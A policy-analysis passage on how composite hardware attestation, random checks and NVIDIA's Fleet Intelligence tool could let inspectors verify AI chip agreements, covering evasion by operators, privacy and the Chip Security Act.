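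The review then has to stay current too, because a report on release 1.2 doesn't cover 1.3, however small the change. If the maker issues an urgent fix and the review takes four weeks, an operator who accepts only reviewed firmware has to run the flawed release until the report arrives. A policy could instead accept the fix on the maker's signature alone for 30 days and require the report after that.

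## What could composite attestation show an outside inspector of AI compute?

An agreement between states might limit who can own advanced AI chips or what owners can do with them. An inspector checking compliance would need to know which chips a server holds, which firmware they run and whether a required control is switched on. The operator could declare all this but has a reason to lie.

Labels and paperwork are weak evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) warns that it may be possible to forge serial numbers on chips and racks. It suggests screening with serial numbers, then confirming with cryptographic attestation of a powered-on chip. Attestation is attractive because the chip signs its answer with a key the operator doesn't hold. Owners already use attestation on their own machines. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) gives the example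 of Google, which checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. An inspector wants the same assurance about someone else's data center.

### What the proposals assume about the server

Most proposals for governing AI chips concern the GPU or other accelerator and leave out the rest of the server. In January 2024, CNAS (2024) outlined a hardened security module for every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date and the chip had a current operating licence, where one applied. The approved firmware could then enforce limits on use and attest to the chip's properties remotely.

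*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes FlexHEG, a design that adds a "guarantee processor" and a tamper-proof enclosure to the AI chip. The processor would verify claims about the chip's use, such as its approximate location or the total computation behind a model, without exposing the owner's data. Optionally, its firmware could also enforce rules.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that attest to their own location, drawing on the CNAS report and on work by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute. It notes that the H100 already has a private key for signing, but that it is unclear how well NVIDIA has secured the key.

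The hardware-backed certificates described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) assume tamper-evident secure boot in the CPUs as well as the AI chips. When loading a workload, the operator would declare whether it was training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets would hold the model weights and data. The paper acknowledges that owners can often turn off secure boot on their hardware. A firmware update could probably remove that option, but vendors' earlier attempts had exploitable flaws.

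| Proposal | What it relies on | Parts of the example server it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | A security module on each AI chip | 8 GPUs |
| FlexHEG | A guarantee processor and enclosure for each AI chip | 8 GPUs |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Tamper-evident secure boot | 8 GPUs and 2 CPUs |

An inspector who wants to count GPUs can reasonably cover only the GPUs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to enforce limits on computing power, excludes CPUs from this kind of tracking. But a claim about what the GPUs are doing also depends on the driver, which runs on the CPU and does not appear in the GPU's evidence. The switches and network cards determine which other GPUs the server can work with, and the BMC may carry the evidence to the inspector. Even the broadest of the three designs in the table leaves out these 13 parts.

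*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates commercial remote attestation as a near-term option, but says a "governance-grade" kind still needs research and development. The mechanisms it considers most necessary for treaties, including on-chip metering of computation and hardware off-switches, also still need research and development.

### How an inspection differs from a tenant's check

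Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP use encryption to shield the software a tenant chose from whoever runs the host. An operator under inspection controls both the host and the guest, so the same encryption hides the workload from the inspector. The guest's launch measurement helps the inspector only if the agreement prescribes the guest's software or the operator discloses enough for the inspector to work out the expected hash.

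An inspector also can't use the tenant's best defence against relay, which is to send the work through an encrypted session with the GPU, because an inspector has no work to send. The operator could show the inspector one server and forward the inspector's challenge to the declared GPUs in another country. An inspector on site, unlike a remote one, can make this much harder by disconnecting the server's network cables, attaching a computer directly and setting a short deadline.

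The operator also keeps the machine for years, with enough time and privacy to carry out the kinds of physical attacks that have already exposed CPU attestation keys. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists tamper resistance against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open problem.

An inspector may also distrust the chip's maker. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that attestation of today's protected environments requires trusting the manufacturer. A Chinese inspector at an American data center would have to believe that no US agency had obtained NVIDIA's signing keys or persuaded the company to build GPUs that report falsely.

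Nuclear arms control has a similar difficulty. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a detector circuit made of about 500 separate, centimetre-scale components, so that inspectors can X-ray or test each one. The paper says that current techniques cannot rule out undeclared logic among the millions of transistors in a digital chip, and a modern GPU has billions of transistors.

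### One inspection of the example server

Suppose an agreement requires GPU firmware that meters computation. The builder of the example server signed a list of its 23 parts before delivery, and the operator has declared the server's location. The inspector sends a nonce, receives a composite package and has a verifier appraise it.

| Question | Can the package settle it? | What the answer rests on |
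|---|---|---|
| Did NVIDIA make the eight GPUs? | Yes | NVIDIA's certificates, and keys that have stayed inside the chips |
| Are they the declared GPUs? | Yes | A list of identities from someone other than the operator |
| Is a listed part missing? | Yes, if every listed part can attest | The builder's signed list |
| Has the operator added an unlisted part? | No, if nobody reports it | A look inside the case |
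| Which firmware did each part load? | Only for parts with a sound root of trust | The roots of trust and the makers' reference values |
| Is the metering control on? | Only if a measurement shows the setting | Firmware that obeys the setting |
| Has it stayed on since the last check? | No | Checks at times the operator can't predict |
| Is the server in the declared building? | No | A visit, or a rough estimate from signal delay |
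| What has the server computed? | No | Trusted workload records, or records of network traffic |
| Does the operator have other servers? | No | Sales records and site visits |

The package provides its strongest evidence about what this server contains and which code it loaded. For the last four questions, it can at best supplement other methods.

The GPU maker's measurement design determines whether the package can show that the metering control is on. If one hash covers the control and ten other on/off settings that the operator may choose, the inspector needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 reference values, one for every permitted combination with the control on. If the GPU instead reports the control in a separate measurement, which SPDM allows as a raw value rather than a hash, the inspector needs only one reference value. The inspector would still need someone to examine the metering code, because a flag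 that reads "on" doesn't prove that the meter counts correctly.

The evidence also describes the servers only at the time it is collected, so it can't show that the operator followed the rule all year. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* notes that most attestation models verify trust only at boot. An operator who knew the date of a check could load the approved firmware that morning and remove it that evening.

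Random checks are harder to evade. If the operator runs forbidden firmware for a fraction *f* of the time, the chance that at least one of *n* independent random checks catches it is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* = 10%, four checks a year have about a 34% chance of catching the operator at least once, and 30 checks have about a 96% chance. The checks work only if the deadline for an answer is shorter than the time the server needs to restart with approved firmware. The inspector also has to treat a missing answer as a reason to investigate, or the operator could avoid any inconvenient check by claiming an outage.

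*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to check what a server computed without relying on attestation by the GPUs or on any processor that both sides trust. Taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world would hash all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash, and a privacy-preserving facility would check it. A gateway device would remove hidden signals in timing or packet headers. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. But the hashes wouldn't show which chips or firmware were inside the cluster, so an inspector might want attestation as well.

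### What the evidence gives away

A composite package shows how many parts a server has, what the operator calls them, and each part's permanent identity and firmware. Packages from a whole data center would show how large the clusters are, how often parts fail and which servers run firmware with known flaws. If the inspector is a government, its intelligence service may also want the list of servers with flawed firmware.

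For their composite token, Sun and colleagues advised showing packages only to authorised verifiers and giving relying parties just the result. In an inspection, a verifier that both sides accept could run on the operator's premises and report only that the eight declared GPUs are present, that each has approved firmware and that metering is on. The inspector would then depend on that verifier, and a short result can hide a lenient policy, so both sides would have to agree beforehand on the policy and the verifier's code.

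Permanent identities need more care, because the inspector has a legitimate use for them. Without them, an operator could show the same eight GPUs at two sites. One solution is for the verifier to replace each identity *d* with a code

*c* = Hash(*k* ‖ *d*)

where *k* is a secret shared only by the verifiers at the two sites. The same GPU gives the same code at both, but the inspector can't match the code to a sales record. If the agreement requires that match, the verifier can make it privately and report only the outcome. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats privacy for chip owners as another open problem, so an inspector shouldn't assume that an operator will accept any of this.

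### NVIDIA's fleet tool

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service already does part of an inspector's job. NVIDIA described it in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers would install to monitor their own GPUs, and it is now generally available. According to NVIDIA, a software agent on the server sends the GPU's signed measurements to NVIDIA's remote attestation service, daily or on demand, and the customer sees a pass or a fail on a dashboard.

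On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it was expanding its export-control compliance programs and would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that its products are still there. NVIDIA had given no start date for the requirement, according to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026).

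The tool estimates location from server telemetry and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Delay limits how far away a server can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply with a round trip of *t* milliseconds comes from at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. An operator can add delay but can't speed up the signal, so a distant server can't appear closer than it is. Voltgrid News cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not always from the Malaysian side of the strait.

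Delay measurement also locates only the device that replies. If the agent replies and the GPU doesn't sign the timed message, the operator can leave the agent in Singapore and move the GPU.

For an inspector, Fleet Intelligence has three further gaps. Its telemetry covers the host and the network, but the attestation that NVIDIA describes covers only the GPUs, which are 8 of the example server's 23 attesters. The agent runs on the operator's machine, so a dishonest operator could alter any data that the GPU hasn't signed. NVIDIA also appraises its own chips, and a government that distrusts Washington would find its verdict hard to accept.

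### Objections and replies

**Backdoors.** Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over possible tracking features in its H20 chip. China's internet regulator demanded documents about an alleged H20 backdoor, and NVIDIA denied that one existed, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*. In August 2025, after the summons, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* said that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". NVIDIA also urged US policymakers to drop proposals for hardware-level tracking or disabling features, calling them a gift to hackers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would also weaken the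 chips and the systems that use them.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the checks, replies that location verification based on timed signals can protect privacy and doesn't enable government surveillance. CNAS says in its primer that well-designed mechanisms could preserve privacy, but that the category also includes undesirable designs.

The objection is much stronger against a module that can block a chip than against one that only reports. An attacker who gained control of the CNAS licensing module could shut down a data center. Signed measurements carry less risk because recent GPUs already produce them and a verifier can't use them to turn anything off. On this reading, NVIDIA is consistent in opposing kill switches while offering a monitoring tool whose agent is read-only and open source. The tool is now opt-in but will become compulsory for some customers.

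An inspector who distrusts the chip manufacturer has no ready solution. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* explores chips that wouldn't require trust in the manufacturer, and one version of FlexHEG uses a separate secure processor that both sides trust. Neither is a product an inspector can use today. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem, but their approach doesn't examine the chips at all.

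**Old hardware.** Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper GPUs such as the H100, but its attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. This limit comes from the service, since an H100 can produce signed reports. Older network cards and many BMCs can't sign anything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a FlexHEG device fitted beside existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and retrofit. New chips would also take more than a year from the start of production to replace most of the old ones.

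Until then, inspectors would have to visit or watch by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends remote video inspections as a cheaper alternative to visits, but warns that an operator could replace the camera feed with a deepfake of a compliant facility.

Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an NVIDIA partner with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that new US export rules meant "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed screening. He said he would still adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund likewise argues that location checks would let the US approve more exports, because officials would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and widespread smuggling.

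Neither reply addresses reference values. The tool is free and NVIDIA maintains its own values, but an inspector who wanted independent values for all 23 parts would need about 20 updates a year, assuming, as before, four releases a year for each type of part.

### The Chip Security Act and the defense bill

The main US proposal is the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on March 26, 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the bill had become more urgent because a Super Micro co-founder had been indicted a week earlier for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers.

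Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him that NVIDIA could meet the mandates, but had put nothing in writing. NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

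By July, the Act was one of three chip bills headed for the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on the website of Senator Banks's office. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved their inclusion, which was the last agreement needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The text of the defense bill, released on December 8, included new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The bill was not yet law, but the House could vote on it that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*.

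Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it may not require attestation. The House committee's March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits or inventories also qualify. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so a smuggler could move chips before the auditors arrived.

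The committee's text concerns a chip's location. A GPU in the approved building would pass that test regardless of what firmware it ran or what had happened to the other 22 parts of its server.
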